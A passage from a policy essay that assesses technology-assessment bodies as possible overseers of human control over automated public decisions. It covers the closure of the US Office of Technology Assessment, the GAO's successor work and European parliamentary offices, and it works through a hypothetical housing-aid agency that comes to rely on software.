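The analysts gave Congress several choices. It could decide that the existing balance between employers and workers was reasonable and leave it alone. If it disagreed, it could see whether the two sides could settle the matter by negotiation. If the technology itself was weakening employees' voice in those negotiations, Congress could step in to restore the balance. The possibility that technology could weaken workers' voice in this way is a small version of the worry that Kulveit and colleagues raised about AI almost forty years later, since people who lose bargaining power also lose the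 means of getting it back. The analysts were more directive on one narrow point. They wrote that if the federal government meant to use its call records to supervise staff, it needed better guidelines to protect those employees.

Representative Don Edwards, who had requested the study, called on Congress to respond to technological threats to people's dignity and privacy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). Congress took several years to produce a bill. In September 1991 a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on a proposal to prevent abuses of electronic monitoring; the Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources published the hearing as *Privacy for Consumers and Workers Act* (1992). A House bill of the same name, introduced in April 1993, had 161 cosponsors, more than a third of the House, but only 9 were Republicans. A subcommittee amended the bill and sent it to the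 full committee. ProPublica's record of the bill, *Privacy for Consumers and Workers Act*, lists no further action.

Thirteen years after the report, federal law on workplace monitoring still rested on a 1986 act with broad exceptions for employers, as Morrissey explained in *Electronic Monitoring in the Workplace* (2000). Members of both parties had just introduced a milder bill that would mainly have required employers to tell staff about monitoring. Connecticut was the only state she found with a law on monitoring, which employers could satisfy by posting a notice. An American Management Association survey found that almost three-quarters of major firms recorded or reviewed their employees' calls, emails or computer files, nearly double the share in 1997.

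The report probably helped to put the issue before Congress, but unions and civil-liberties groups also wanted action, so its contribution is hard to judge. The office had given Congress a clear description of a loss of control while the practice was still spreading, but it had no means of following up, and Congress was free to do nothing.

### How Congress closed the office

Republicans won both chambers in the November 1994 elections, and Newt Gingrich became Speaker of the House. The Senate Republicans soon publicly supported abolishing the office. Ron Packard, the Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on Congress's own budget, wrote a bill for 1996 that gave the office no money. The office's budget at the time was about $22 million.

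The office's defenders tried to save a smaller version of it. Vic Fazio, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, moved to restore its funding. Amo Houghton, a Republican from New York, then proposed changing Fazio's amendment so that it would cut the budget to $15 million, remove 50 of 190 jobs, and move the rest into the Congressional Research Service, part of the Library of Congress. The House and Senate voted as follows.

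| Date in 1995 | Chamber | Question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 June | House | Change Fazio's amendment to Houghton's plan | 228 | 201 |
| 21 June | House | Adopt the plan | 213 | 214 |
| 22 June | House | Adopt the plan (second attempt) | 220 | 204 |
| 20 July | Senate | Keep the office's functions, with $15 million | 45 | 54 |

The second vote caused an uproar. Democrats accused the Republican leadership of ignoring two members who were still trying to vote, according to the American Institute of Physics bulletin *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995). Dick Armey, the majority leader, defended the procedure but admitted that many members, especially Republicans, felt the leadership had taken their victory from them. The House agreed to vote again the next day.

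Packard argued against the plan to the end. He warned that it would take $16.5 million from the Library of Congress, which would have to cut its cataloguing of new holdings by a quarter and its preservation work by 15 to 20 percent. He also told members that the Speaker strongly opposed the plan. According to the Congressional Research Service's history, the transfer failed, but the roll call in the Congressional Record's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995) shows that the House approved it.

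The Senate appropriations committee thought the office and the Congressional Research Service worked so differently that a merger would damage the research service. Ernest Hollings, a Democrat, led a last attempt to fund the office, with support from the Republicans Orrin Hatch and Ted Stevens. His amendment would have given it $15 million and required a plan to combine it with Congress's auditors and printers by 2002. The amendment lost by nine votes.

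A conference committee from both chambers then reconciled the two bills. AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995) noted that all but one of the likely Republican members seemed opposed to keeping the office. Packard had already promised to fight for closure there. The committee's version provided $6,115,000 for an orderly shutdown, including severance pay, according to the Congressional Record (September 1995). The Congressional Research Service reports that the office received $3.6 million for closing. President Clinton vetoed the bill on 3 October for a reason unrelated to the office, objecting that Congress had taken care of its own business before the people's. Congress passed an identical bill, which he signed on 19 November.

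### Four explanations for the closure

Packard presented the closure as a way to save money. He called the office's staff "good, solid professionals" but argued that the Congressional Research Service, Congress's auditors and the National Academy of Sciences could do the same work. The saving was small. The Senate's version of the bill cut spending on Congress by $200 million from the year before, and the office's whole budget was about a ninth of that cut. Houghton's plan would have delivered a third of the saving from closure and kept most of the analysts. The leadership opposed it, which suggests that they cared more about abolishing an agency than about the money. Granger Morgan, who had chaired the panel for *The Electronic Supervisor*, wrote at the time that the office was small and "got lost in the dust of the political stampede" to downsize.

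Packard also complained that the office had extended its mission "beyond science". An overseer of human agency would attract the same complaint, because it would ask mostly about staffing, skills and appeals.

Other accounts emphasise that many Republicans considered the office partisan. The worst quarrel concerned President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against nuclear missiles. In 1984 the office published a sceptical background paper by Ashton Carter, later a secretary of defense. A study by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused staff of trying to discredit the project, and objected that the three experts the director asked to review the paper were unsympathetic to missile defence. Yet the same study found the office's quality controls as careful as those of Congress's other agencies. Senator Jesse Helms repeated the charge of bias in 1988.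 *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025), an article that argues for reviving the office, reports that Morgan still thinks its highly visible work on missile defence got it into trouble.

The distrust was real, but Republicans did not close the office when they controlled the Senate in 1984, and its budget rose for another decade. Partisanship explains the new leaders' choice of this agency better than it explains the timing of the closure.

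A more common complaint was that the office was slow. Robert Walker, a former chair of the House Science Committee, wrote in 2001 that reports too often "came well after the decisions had been made". A Congress lasts two years, so a chair who asked for an assessment in the first month might receive it as the term ended. The office tried to help sooner with briefings, testimony and short papers, but in its early years critics had accused it of producing too many short analyses. Congress had funded the office since the 1970s despite both complaints.

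The last explanation is that the office had few defenders. Since mainly committee chairs could order its reports, most members had little reason to fight for it. The political scientist Bruce Bimber, in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), saw neutrality as the office's way to survive among committees with conflicting aims. Taking sides would have made enemies, but its caution also meant that no party or interest group depended on it. Although 220 members voted to keep the office, its supporters did not control the conference committee, and too few people outside Congress knew about the office to make closing it politically damaging. AIP had warned in July that such a small item could easily be dropped without significant public support.

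The evidence suggests that a new majority determined to shrink Congress closed the office, and that the office's slowness, reputation and small circle of users made it an easy choice. An overseer of human agency would be at greater risk, because it would criticise savings that are popular now to prevent a loss that voters could not yet see.

### The housing agency before the office

Suppose the office had survived and the housing-aid agency were one of many local agencies that distribute federal money. In the third year, when the system begins to decide applications, the chair of the House committee responsible for housing asks for an assessment of automated benefit decisions, and the board agrees. The advisory panel might include a caseworkers' union, a tenants' group, two software suppliers and a judge who hears appeals.

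The analysts could find out more than the commissioner or the Finnish committee. Federal departments would have to give them the information and statistics they asked for. They could pay a university to have experienced caseworkers decide blind samples of cases at 20 agencies, if the agencies agreed, and compare the results. Comparing many agencies might show whether staff generally correct fewer of the system's mistakes when caseloads rise, which a study of one agency could not establish. If a supplier refused to release its logs, the board could subpoena them by majority vote. With the board's twelve voting seats split evenly between the parties, a subpoena that one party opposed would need the vote of at least one of that party's members.

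The report would probably arrive in the fifth year, after the agency had shrunk to ten caseworkers. It might give Congress four options: leave the agencies alone, require a blind sample every year, set a minimum number of trained caseworkers, or forbid refusals that no person has read. Congress could then hold a hearing and let a bill die, as it did with workplace monitoring. A report requested in the first year would have arrived in time, but a committee chair would have had to be worried about the software when it only summarised applications.

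The office passes the *remit* test because the Act covers the social and political effects of any technology. Its remit is slightly weaker than that of the Finnish committee, whose members can all press for a subject at its meetings, because someone with the right to start a study still had to do so. It passes the *reach* test because of its subpoena power, the only power among the bodies discussed so far that extends to private suppliers. It passes the *information* test only for the length of one study, because following the agencies year after year would have required a new request or a director and board willing to keep the subject open.

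The office fails the *reply* test completely. Nobody had to answer its reports, and since they seldom recommended anything, a minister or agency head had little to answer. This restraint kept the office acceptable to both parties but made its work easy to ignore. The office also fails the *durability* test. Its board was well protected against capture by one party, but Congress could close the office by not renewing its funding for a year.

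### What Congress has instead

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, gradually took over some of the OTA's work. In 2002 it ran a trial assessment of biometric technologies for identifying travellers at the border, and by April 2020 it had published 16 assessments. In 2019, after Congress asked for a more prominent unit, the GAO created a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team, which has grown from 49 people to more than 100, according to Transformer.

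The GAO told Duffany in September 2025 that it had published close to 40 technology assessments since 2019. It also issues two-page explainers, including one on AI agents, and in November 2024 it began an annual report on technologies that could affect Americans within ten years. The shorter publications address the old complaint about slowness. But a member of Congress can learn only what AI agents are from a two-page explainer. Finding out which government agencies let such systems decide cases, and whether staff can still overrule them, requires collecting data.

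Sceptics have long doubted that the GAO's auditors would make good technology assessors. In the 1995 Senate debate over closing the Office of Technology Assessment, Charles Grassley pointed out that only 4 percent of GAO staff had doctorates, compared with 58 percent at the office. The GAO has since hired many more specialists, and Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls its technology assessment unit "better than nothing" but no full replacement. The unit also has a weak legal basis. As of 2020, Congress had never authorised the GAO by law to do technology assessments, and had only instructed it to do them in the reports that accompany spending bills. One such report, for the 2005 budget, limited it to topics supported by the leaders of both chambers.

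The GAO then faced a proposed cut much larger than the one that ended the old office. In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that would have reduced the GAO's budget by 49 percent, according to *OTA*, a Center for Study of Responsive Law web page that campaigns for the office's revival. Gene Dodaro, who headed the GAO, warned that he would have to shed 63 percent of his staff, stop all technical assistance to Congress and reduce spending on science and technology. The funding law that ended that autumn's government shutdown instead kept the agency's budget roughly level.

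### Restarting the old office or building on the new one

Congress ended the office's funding and arranged for the disposal of its computers and library, but never repealed the 1972 Act that created it, so a new appropriation might be enough to bring it back. The Congressional Research Service advises that Congress should probably state its intention clearly, since the 1995 funding law also refers to the office's "abolition". The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises on how agencies make decisions, is a precedent. It also lost its funding in 1995, and Congress re-established it in 2009 with $1.5 million.

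Supporters of the old office have come close to restarting it once, in 2019, when the House approved $6 million for it but the final budget left the money out. On 2 May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for the same amount for 2026, and again the office got nothing. The $6 million would only have been enough to start the office. Transformer puts its last budget at about $45 million in today's money, and Zach Graves, who has argued for reviving it since 2018, thinks an equivalent would now cost nearer $100 million.

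Political support has been shrinking. A bill to rename and modernise the office had 51 cosponsors in the 2019–2020 Congress, 31 in the next and 11 in the one after. Only one of the 51 was a Republican. In the Senate, the Republican Thom Tillis had sponsored a matching bill, but his staff said in 2025 that he did not plan to do so again.

Two draft bills from 2026 build on the existing agencies. Both come from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress. Neither names a sponsor or has a bill number, which a bill gets only when a member introduces it.

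The first, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), would write the GAO's unit into law and guarantee its staff "complete research independence". It would give the unit a separate line in the GAO's budget request and authorise $13.4 million a year, less than $134,000 for each of its more than 100 staff. Any member of Congress could request its services, and the director could begin some studies without a request. After ten years the unit would need renewal by Congress, which would first receive evaluations from the unit's director and the head of the GAO.

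The commission's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* would create a Congressional Science and Technology Advisor, a position similar to one that the National Academy of Public Administration proposed to Congress in 2019. The Speaker of the House and the Senate's president pro tempore would appoint the adviser for five years, from candidates already working at the Congressional Research Service or the GAO's unit. Executive agencies would have to disclose information on request unless a law prohibited it. The adviser would answer questions, help committees hire experts and arrange monthly briefings with contributions from leaders of technology companies. Those briefings would be a poor source for an overseer of human agency unless someone else also spoke for the people subject to the companies' products. A hostile majority in either chamber could remove the adviser by resolution.

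The draft adds the new adviser to several existing laws right after the words "the Office of Technology Assessment", which those laws still contain thirty years after the office closed.

Advocates of reviving the office have a good argument about independence. Daniel Schuman of the American Governance Institute, who has written on modernising it, wants a separate body with its own budget line and close ties to members. The present unit is a small part of the GAO and could lose its staff whenever the GAO had to save money. Dodaro's letter showed that it would be among the first affected. The old board also gave both parties an equal say in choosing subjects, which the GAO cannot offer. Grassley, who sat on the board, vouched for it as a safeguard.

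The main argument against revival is that Congress does not want it. Michael McCord, who helped to write the 2019 study for the National Academy of Public Administration, told a House committee that he would not call revival a terrible idea, but that Congress had consistently chosen against it for 25 years. He also questioned whether support would last. An office reopened with votes from only one party would start with the partisan reputation that helped to close the original. Unless Congress rewrote the Act, revival would also bring back the old statute's faults, including the lack of any requirement to respond to the office's reports.

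The GAO looks like the better base for watching over human agency. Its auditors are already used to asking agencies about their staffing. Federal law also requires agencies to tell Congress in writing what they have done about the GAO's recommendations, so the GAO comes much closer than the old office to passing the *reply* test. A technology assessment that only sets out options would not trigger that requirement. A committee chair who wanted to know about automated housing decisions would therefore do best to ask the GAO for both a nationwide assessment of the technology and an audit with recommendations that the federal housing department would have to answer.

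## Testing Europe's parliamentary technology assessment offices

Congress closed its technology assessment office, but the European parliaments that set up their own have mostly kept them. According to *Cross-European Technology Assessment*, six offices founded the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network (EPTA) in 1990 on the initiative of Lord Kennet, who chaired the British office's advisory board. Five of the six are still full members, and the sixth, the Danish Board of Technology, lost its state funding.

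According to EPTA's website, a full member must serve a parliament and have its own budget and secretariat. Some members are groups of politicians, some are units of a parliament's staff, and others are independent institutes. An overseer's form largely determines who can choose a subject and who can demand documents.

### Who picks the subjects and does the work

Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) is a small team of analysts employed by Parliament. A board of MPs, peers and outside experts approves the subjects they study. The analysts interview researchers, officials, companies and campaigners, send drafts to outside reviewers, and mostly publish short briefings without recommendations. Recent briefings cover legal aid, children in care and deep-sea mining. Short briefings avoid the slowness that critics complained of in the US office, but they leave analysts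 room only to summarise existing knowledge about automated decisions.

In France, 18 deputies and 18 senators form the parliamentary office for evaluating scientific and technological choices (OPECST). They can study only subjects referred to them by a parliamentary committee or by the leadership of either chamber, which sometimes acts at the request of a party group's chair, 60 deputies or 40 senators. Members investigate and write the reports themselves, with help from a small secretariat. They have the same right as parliament's budget rapporteurs to inspect public bodies and see their documents. If they meet resistance, they can ask their chamber for the powers of a committee of inquiry for up to six months, which would let them summon a private supplier.

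The European Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA) also consists of elected members. They choose the subjects, and outside researchers write most of the studies under contract.

According to TAB (2025), the German Bundestag contracts out its entire Office of Technology Assessment (TAB) to the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, and two other institutes have worked with it since 2013. The Bundestag committee responsible for research decides what TAB studies and receives the results. The researchers control their methods and findings, but they cannot start a study unless the committee wants it.

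The Dutch Rathenau Instituut is more independent. It dates from 1986, when the cabinet and parliament gave it the task of supporting democratic debate and decisions about technology. It belongs to the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences but has its own board and sets its own programme, while also accepting requests from parliament and ministries. Under an agreement with the education ministry, its research programmes now run for six years instead of two, with a review every two years, according to its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026).

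The institute received €7.1 million in 2025, of which €6.0 million came from the education ministry. Most of the rest came from projects for the European Union, ministries and other clients. The institute tries to keep this outside income below 20 percent of its basic grant, and the share was 18 percent in 2025. Before accepting a project, it checks that the work fits its task and that it will be allowed to publish the results.

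The Norwegian Board of Technology, which the government set up in 1999, also chooses its own subjects and advises parliament, the government and the public.

| Office | Who chooses the subjects | Who does the work | Usual product |
|---|---|---|---|
| POST (United Kingdom) | A board of MPs, peers and experts | Analysts on Parliament's staff | Short briefings |
| OPECST (France) | Committees and the chambers' leaders | Deputies and senators | Reports with recommendations |
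| STOA (European Parliament) | A panel of members | Mostly researchers under contract | Studies with policy options |
| TAB (Germany) | A Bundestag committee | Research institutes under contract | Long studies, short papers and foresight reports |
| Rathenau Instituut (Netherlands) | The institute, with requests from parliament and ministries | Its own researchers | Reports, surveys and public dialogues |
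| Norwegian Board of Technology | The board | Its secretariat and expert groups | Reports and public debate |

None of these offices can oblige a government to answer.

### The consensus conference

The Danish Board of Technology was best known abroad for involving the public in its work. *Danish Board of Technology threatened with closure* (2011), an article by Vetenskap & Allmänhet, a Swedish organisation that promotes public engagement with science, lists consensus conferences among the board's specialities. In a consensus conference, a panel of ordinary people questions experts, who do not have to agree with one another, and writes the conclusions. The board held its first in 1987, on gene technology in industry and agriculture.

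1. The board picks a subject that politicians will soon have to decide, and appoints a planning group with differing views to keep the programme balanced.
2. It recruits about 15 people who have no professional stake in the subject, with a mix of ages, occupations, education and home regions.
3. The panel spends two weekends on introductory material, writes the questions it wants answered, and helps to choose the experts.
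4. At a public conference lasting three or four days, the experts answer those questions and the panel cross-examines them.
5. The panel withdraws to write a report that all its members can accept.
6. The panel reads out the report. Experts may correct errors of fact but may not change the conclusions, and the board sends the text to members of parliament and the press.

The method suits questions about human agency because experts cannot look up how much control people want to keep. A ministry and a software supplier would probably discuss the cost and accuracy of automated housing decisions. People who might one day apply for housing help could ask whom a family would speak to after a refusal, or whether a machine should be allowed to refuse anyone.

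Dutch experience suggests that the public asks different questions from politicians. The Rathenau Instituut and a science museum held conversations with more than 600 people, many of them at a music festival and other events, about growing embryo-like structures from stem cells. Politicians had mostly debated how to balance protecting the embryo against scientific progress. The participants also cared about the purpose of the research, the conditions under which it would take place, and how people would eventually use it.

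Fifteen people are too few to represent a country, though, and the need for agreement may hide differences between them. A panel also cannot find out what is happening inside a particular agency, but it could give an overseer a standard to work with. For example, if a panel concluded that a person must read every refusal that could leave a family homeless, an overseer could measure how often a person reads them.

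### The joint report on AI and democracy

In October 2024 the EPTA network published *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy*. The Norwegian Board of Technology, which chaired the network that year, asked members how AI was affecting elections and public debate, how parliaments and public services used it, and how democracies could govern it. Nineteen members and associates, including the American and Japanese ones, each wrote a chapter on their own country or region, and three editors in Oslo wrote the summary. The method was quick and covered many countries, but the network did not collect comparable data, so the findings depend on what each office knew.

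The editors had no reports of AI having a lasting or systematic influence on elections. Most uses in public services were simple, such as chatbots and transcription. The editors wrote that "to automate decision-making using AI is still mostly off the table", and advised caution wherever automated decisions would affect people's lives.

That finding offers limited reassurance, because the Austrian chapter of the same publication describes a finance ministry unit that uses machine learning to choose which tax cases officials inspect and to identify wrongful benefit claims. Officials may still make every final decision, but the software influences whom they investigate. The housing agency was at a similar stage when its system only ranked applications. An office that asks only whether machines make the final decision would notice this kind of influence a year or more late.

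Parliaments also delegate work to AI. The French parliament and government use a language model to summarise amendments, comment on them and send each one to the right committee or ministry. This work used to take one person 6 to 10 hours and now takes 15 minutes. Sorting amendments is less sensitive than refusing housing aid, but parliament's officials learn about a bill partly by reading the amendments, so an overseer would want them to do the job by hand occasionally.

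When the editors discuss control, they worry mainly about which companies and countries have it. A handful of mostly American firms have the skills, data and computing power to build leading AI models, so the editors recommend that governments secure computing power and models of their own. They mention human oversight as a common element of national guidelines, but in the summary they pay little attention to whether the humans could still decide a case if the system were switched off.

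The network presented the results to representatives of 27 parliaments in Oslo on 21 October 2024, and TAB's *Artificial intelligence and democracy* includes a German translation of the summary. The members then turned to other subjects, with a joint report on energy in 2025 and a conference on urban transport in November 2026 (EPTA, 2026). Nobody has asked the same offices the 2024 questions again, although their answers about automated decisions may well have changed.

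### National work since 2025

In Austria, the Institute of Technology Assessment (ITA) at the Academy of Sciences sent parliament a short assessment of generative AI in May 2023 and advised it to take up the matter. Parliament commissioned a full study in spring 2024. The researchers described the technology and its opportunities, then examined the risks and options for dealing with them. An advisory group of members of parliament discussed an interim report that July. The report concluded that AI might quickly change the conditions in which democratic processes take place, so far-reaching consequences for democracies could not be ruled out. The final study appeared in March 2025, and ITA's English summary, *Generative AI and Democracy*, appeared in April.

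In the Austrian work, an office raised a subject before parliament had asked for it. But the study mostly concerns how people inform themselves and form opinions, and even a well-informed housing applicant may have nobody to appeal to.

The Rathenau Instituut has come closer to addressing delegated decisions. In its 2025 work on digital dependence, it warned that teachers, civil servants and journalists could lose some of their say over how they work, what choices they make and what they treat as important. Society could then lose control of core processes in many public sectors. In 2026 it repeated the point to Rob Jetten's new government in *Naar een beter digitaal Nederland* ("Towards a better digital Netherlands"), arguing that organisations that outsource their digital processes to large technology companies gradually hand over control of their core processes too.

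This is the closest any of these offices comes to the thesis of gradual disempowerment. The institute notes that the Dutch tax, customs and benefits services had all decided to move to Microsoft 365, and that the research organisation TNO had reported a sharp rise in the government's use of generative AI, much of it running on American models. Politicians broadly agree that the country depends too much on foreign suppliers. The institute thinks progress is slow because nobody has settled what independence means, and because policy is too remote from the people who buy software. It recommends clear targets, changes to purchasing and a survey of critical systems.

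However, its diagnosis depends heavily on who owns the technology. Buying from a Dutch firm would protect the housing agency from American sanctions or a foreign takeover, but the ten remaining caseworkers would be no better at judging a case without the system. An overseer would need to ask about both the supplier and the staff's skills.

The institute also consults the public on these questions. *How Many Pixels Does a Hug Have* (Willems, de Groot and colleagues, 2026) reports the first results, on digital technology and relationships, of a dialogue programme requested by the Dutch interior ministry. Many participants worried that AI would seem to offer company while eroding social contact without anyone noticing. Parts on democracy and the living environment will follow. To prepare for the part on democracy, the institute held two panels in 2025, where about 50 people at a time could discuss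 questions such as whether a digital judge would be desirable.

The institute has raised these concerns before. In *Human rights in the robot age*, van Est and Kool (2017) warned of AI that steers people's behaviour and of care robots that get in the way of human contact, and proposed a right to meaningful contact with other people.

### When ministers answer and companies do not

Two other Dutch studies show how much an office without legal powers can achieve. The House of Representatives asked the institute how companies track people online and what this does to privacy, autonomy and security. *The Price of Free Internet* (Das, Wals and colleagues, 2025), published in June 2025, set out alternatives, such as advertising based on a page's content instead of the reader's history. In the institute's view, existing laws had not dealt with the risks. In December the state secretary responsible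 for digital affairs, Eddie van Marum, replied in writing that he took the concerns seriously.

Members of parliament sometimes follow up on such replies. After the cabinet responded to a Rathenau study on research funding, three party groups sent the education minister written questions about it. In practice, therefore, the government answers the institute's reports, at least when parliament has shown an interest.

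Companies have been less forthcoming. In September 2025 the House asked the institute to investigate whether recommendation algorithms could influence elections. After the October election, the researchers reported that they had difficulty establishing whether anyone had organised interference, because they lacked internal data from platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. They suggested that members ask the platforms to publish their own evaluations. The housing agency's supplier could also withhold its logs.

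### Single studies and repeated ones

None of these offices appears to count the decisions that public bodies delegate to AI, or to check each year whether staff can still overrule it. They mostly publish one study per subject. Some do repeat their studies of other subjects, though, so they have the skills to do the same for AI.

The best example is the Rathenau Instituut's survey of public trust in science, which it has run every few years since 2012. Nearly 8,400 people answered the latest one. Average trust barely moved in four years, from 7.4 to 7.5 out of 10. But the share of people with little trust grew from about 10 to 15 percent, and the share with a great deal of trust grew from 21 to 34 percent. A single survey would not have shown these changes. The institute could also ask a few thousand caseworkers every two years how many cases they had decided without the software and when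 they had last overruled it. Their answers would show a trend that no study of one agency could.

The German office, TAB, monitors risks to critical infrastructure with its Resilience Radar and publishes an annual foresight report, according to a TAB leaflet. It could also monitor whether public services can operate without their AI systems. The Austrian institute, ITA, regularly updates its reports for parliament on future subjects. Its *Foresight und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2025) covers six new subjects, including AI agents, and updates six others. The Austrian Parliament's topic sheet *KI-Agenten* describes agents that could book a whole holiday if they had access to someone's calendar. Updating such a sheet would show how the technology had improved, but finding out how many agencies use it would take a separate survey.

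EPTA lists a new German project on the potential and risks of AI agents and a new Dutch one titled "Does convenience serve people?", which is a good question to ask about gradual delegation to AI.

The offices are also starting to rely on AI themselves. TAB's *Generative AI and parliamentary TA* reports that the office found uses for language models in almost every phase of its work and tested one that picks out emerging topics from newspapers and social media. TAB has written guidelines for its staff. Its results would need the same occasional check against human judgement as the Finnish committee's.

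### How Denmark and Flanders lost their offices

Denmark created a temporary technology board in 1986, and its parliament made the board a permanent public institution by law in 1995. The national budget for 2012 included a plan to close it. On 18 November 2011 the heads of the other European offices wrote to every member of the Danish parliament, praising the board's "leading role in parliamentary technology assessment and deliberative processes" (EPTA, 2011). The chair of the Bundestag's research committee also protested that Denmark would cut itself off from international work just as it was expanding (Bundestag, *Planned Closure of the Danish Board of Technology*).

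Letters from foreign colleagues, who had no vote in Denmark, failed to save the public board. A private foundation replaced it on 20 June 2012, according to EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*. The foundation expected a turnover of about 9 million Danish kroner (€1.2 million) a year from projects for outside clients. It planned to adopt rules to keep those clients at a distance and to set up separate companies for some of its business.

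The foundation can still run consensus conferences, but it must find someone to pay for each project. That would be a serious weakness in an overseer of human agency. Repeated checks on the housing agency would need a client to pay for them year after year, and the obvious candidates are the agency itself, the ministry that wants the savings, and the company that sold the software.

The Flemish Parliament founded a similar institute in 2000 and closed it in 2012, as the US Congress had done with its own office. Neither Denmark nor Flanders is among the 14 members listed in EPTA's *Full Members*, although Denmark remains an associate.

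### What research says about influence

Researchers have described these offices more thoroughly than they have measured their effects. In 2016 Michael Nentwich, who directs the Austrian institute, compared the institutions and practices of 15 members of the EPTA network, which still offers his study on its website as its systematic comparison. An earlier booklet covers 17 bodies, but EPTA explains in the introduction that each body wrote its own chapter, so the booklet is better evidence of how they are set up than of whether they succeed.

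PACITA, a project that the European Union funded from 2011 to 2015, tried to spread technology assessment to places without an office. The Danish board led it, and lost its state funding during the first half of the project. PACITA studied Lithuania, Portugal and Wallonia, the French-speaking region of Belgium, among other places, and all three now have associate members in the network. PACITA may have helped, but interest in technology was growing anyway, and three cases are weak evidence.

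An older European project, TAMI, sorted the effects of technology assessment into increased knowledge, changed opinions and new action. Increased knowledge is the easiest effect to show and new action the hardest. People often credit the 1987 Danish conference with persuading parliament to exclude genetic engineering of animals from a research programme, a rare case in which a specific decision followed a panel's advice. The Rathenau Instituut's board claims that the institute's advice on radioactive waste helped the government rethink its policy, and that members of parliament often used the institute's work on embryos in debates. Both claims are plausible, but the board is judging its own institute.

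The education ministry commissioned an external evaluation of the institute in 2024, which led to new advisory groups that include outside critics. The institute has also agreed to have outside scientists and users review its work every two years. Such reviews can show whether readers find the work sound and useful. Someone would have to compare recommendations with what ministries later did to find out whether the work changes decisions. The Welsh commissioner's office has tried to make this kind of comparison.

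### The housing agency before the offices

Suppose the housing-aid agency is Dutch. When the agency's system begins to decide applications in the third year, the Rathenau Instituut could start a study without asking permission, since its programme on digital dependence already covers control over public services. Its researchers could interview caseworkers and hold a citizens' panel with people who have applied for help. They could also propose the blind sample and the planted mistakes, but they would need the agency's agreement to carry them out. If the agency refused, they could publish the refusal and hope that a member of parliament took it up.

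If the study took a year and the minister replied as quickly as van Marum did, the reply would come around the middle of the fourth year, too late to keep most of the caseworkers. The institute could have started earlier without anyone's approval, if someone there had thought such dull software worth paying to study.

In France, a deputy on the housing committee could persuade the committee to refer the subject to OPECST. The member in charge could visit the agency, read its staffing records and, if granted inquiry powers, question the supplier under oath. That would produce the best evidence any of these offices could obtain. But deputies and senators have other work, and the extra powers run out after six months. Parliament would have to start again to learn whether the caseworkers' skills were still declining two years later.

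In Britain or Germany, a briefing or a long study of automated benefits might use the agency as one example. Members of parliament would understand the problem better, but no official would have to respond.

### The five tests

The four national offices whose form differs most score as follows.

| Test | POST | OPECST | TAB | Rathenau Instituut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remit | In part | In part | In part | Pass |
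| Reach | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Information | Fail | In part | Fail | Fail |
| Reply | Fail | Fail | Fail | In part |
| Durability | In part | Pass | In part | In part |

On *remit*, all four may study the social effects of technology, so none needs a new law. The Rathenau Instituut passes fully because it can start a study on its own initiative, while the others depend on a board, a committee or the leaders of a chamber. On *reach*, OPECST differs from the other three, which can approach anyone but have no legal right to an answer. OPECST passes the *information* test only in part, because its members' rights help them during a single investigation but do not provide a yearly count.

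The Dutch institute's partial pass on *reply* is based on practice rather than law, and applies mostly to studies that parliament requested. A minister who didn't want to discuss ten caseworkers and a 1 percent rate of changes could choose not to reply.

On *durability*, OPECST has the advantage of a statute and of members who would have to abolish their own office. POST depends on the parliament that employs its analysts, and TAB depends on a contract that the Bundestag must keep renewing. The Rathenau Instituut has lasted forty years, but more than four fifths of its income comes from one ministry. Its six-year programmes are the best protection any of these offices has for work on a subject that develops slowly, since they outlast the normal four-year term of a Dutch parliament. If an institute started recording the number of people who decide housing cases during the first year of such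 a programme, it would still be doing so when the agency had only ten of them left.

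## Choosing how much power to give

None of Europe's technology assessment offices can require a government to respond, and the Welsh commissioner can do so only through a review. A legislature that asked one of these bodies to watch over human agency could also give it stronger powers. Israel and Hungary each created a body for future generations with more power than the Welsh commissioner has, but the Israeli body lasted five years and the Hungarian one lost its independence after less than four.

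### Five rungs

An overseer's powers can be roughly ranked by strength. The weakest is the power to publish its findings. A stronger one is the power to make a public body reply, and stronger still are the powers to delay a decision, challenge it in court or veto it. Legislators can grant these powers in any order. For example, the board of the US Office of Technology Assessment could subpoena a company's records, but nobody had to answer the office's reports.

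| Power | What the overseer could do about the housing agency | What the agency could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | Report that ten caseworkers now handle 50,000 applications a year | Ignore the report |
| Require a reply | Make the agency explain in public why ten are enough | Give a poor reason and carry on |
| Delay a decision | Hold up automatic decisions for three months while experienced caseworkers judge a blind sample | Go ahead afterwards, whatever the sample showed |
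| Go to court | Ask a judge to enforce a specific duty, such as handing over staffing records | Continue with anything lawful |
| Veto | Forbid automatic decisions | Let its caseworkers leave anyway |

A delay would help most in the third year, when the agency is about to let its system decide applications and still employs people who could judge the sample. The system would keep ranking applications, so families would wait no longer than before, and the agency would lose a few months of savings. By the end of the fourth year, a delay would protect very little.

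However, an overseer can only delay or veto a decision that someone makes. The agency lost 90 caseworkers because managers left posts empty one at a time, and nobody proposed cutting 90 posts. A right to sue, which Welsh ministers may consider giving the commissioner, would add little without a specific rule to enforce, such as a law requiring a person to read every refusal.

A veto could also do harm. If an overseer mistook an improved system's low rate of changes for a loss of control and switched the system off, it might bring back more than a thousand wrong decisions a year at the housing agency, and the affected families would have good reason to blame the overseer.

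### Israel's commissioner and the power to delay

In October 2000 Yosef Lapid, a member of Israel's parliament, the Knesset, proposed a commissioner who would examine bills on behalf of people not yet born. According to the bill's explanatory notes, politicians leave long-run consequences to "another government or another Knesset". The notes gave the example of the Millennium Bug, a fault in how computers stored dates, which earlier attention might have prevented. The Knesset passed the law in March 2001, and Shlomo Shoham, a former judge who had been legal adviser to its constitution committee, became the first commissioner.

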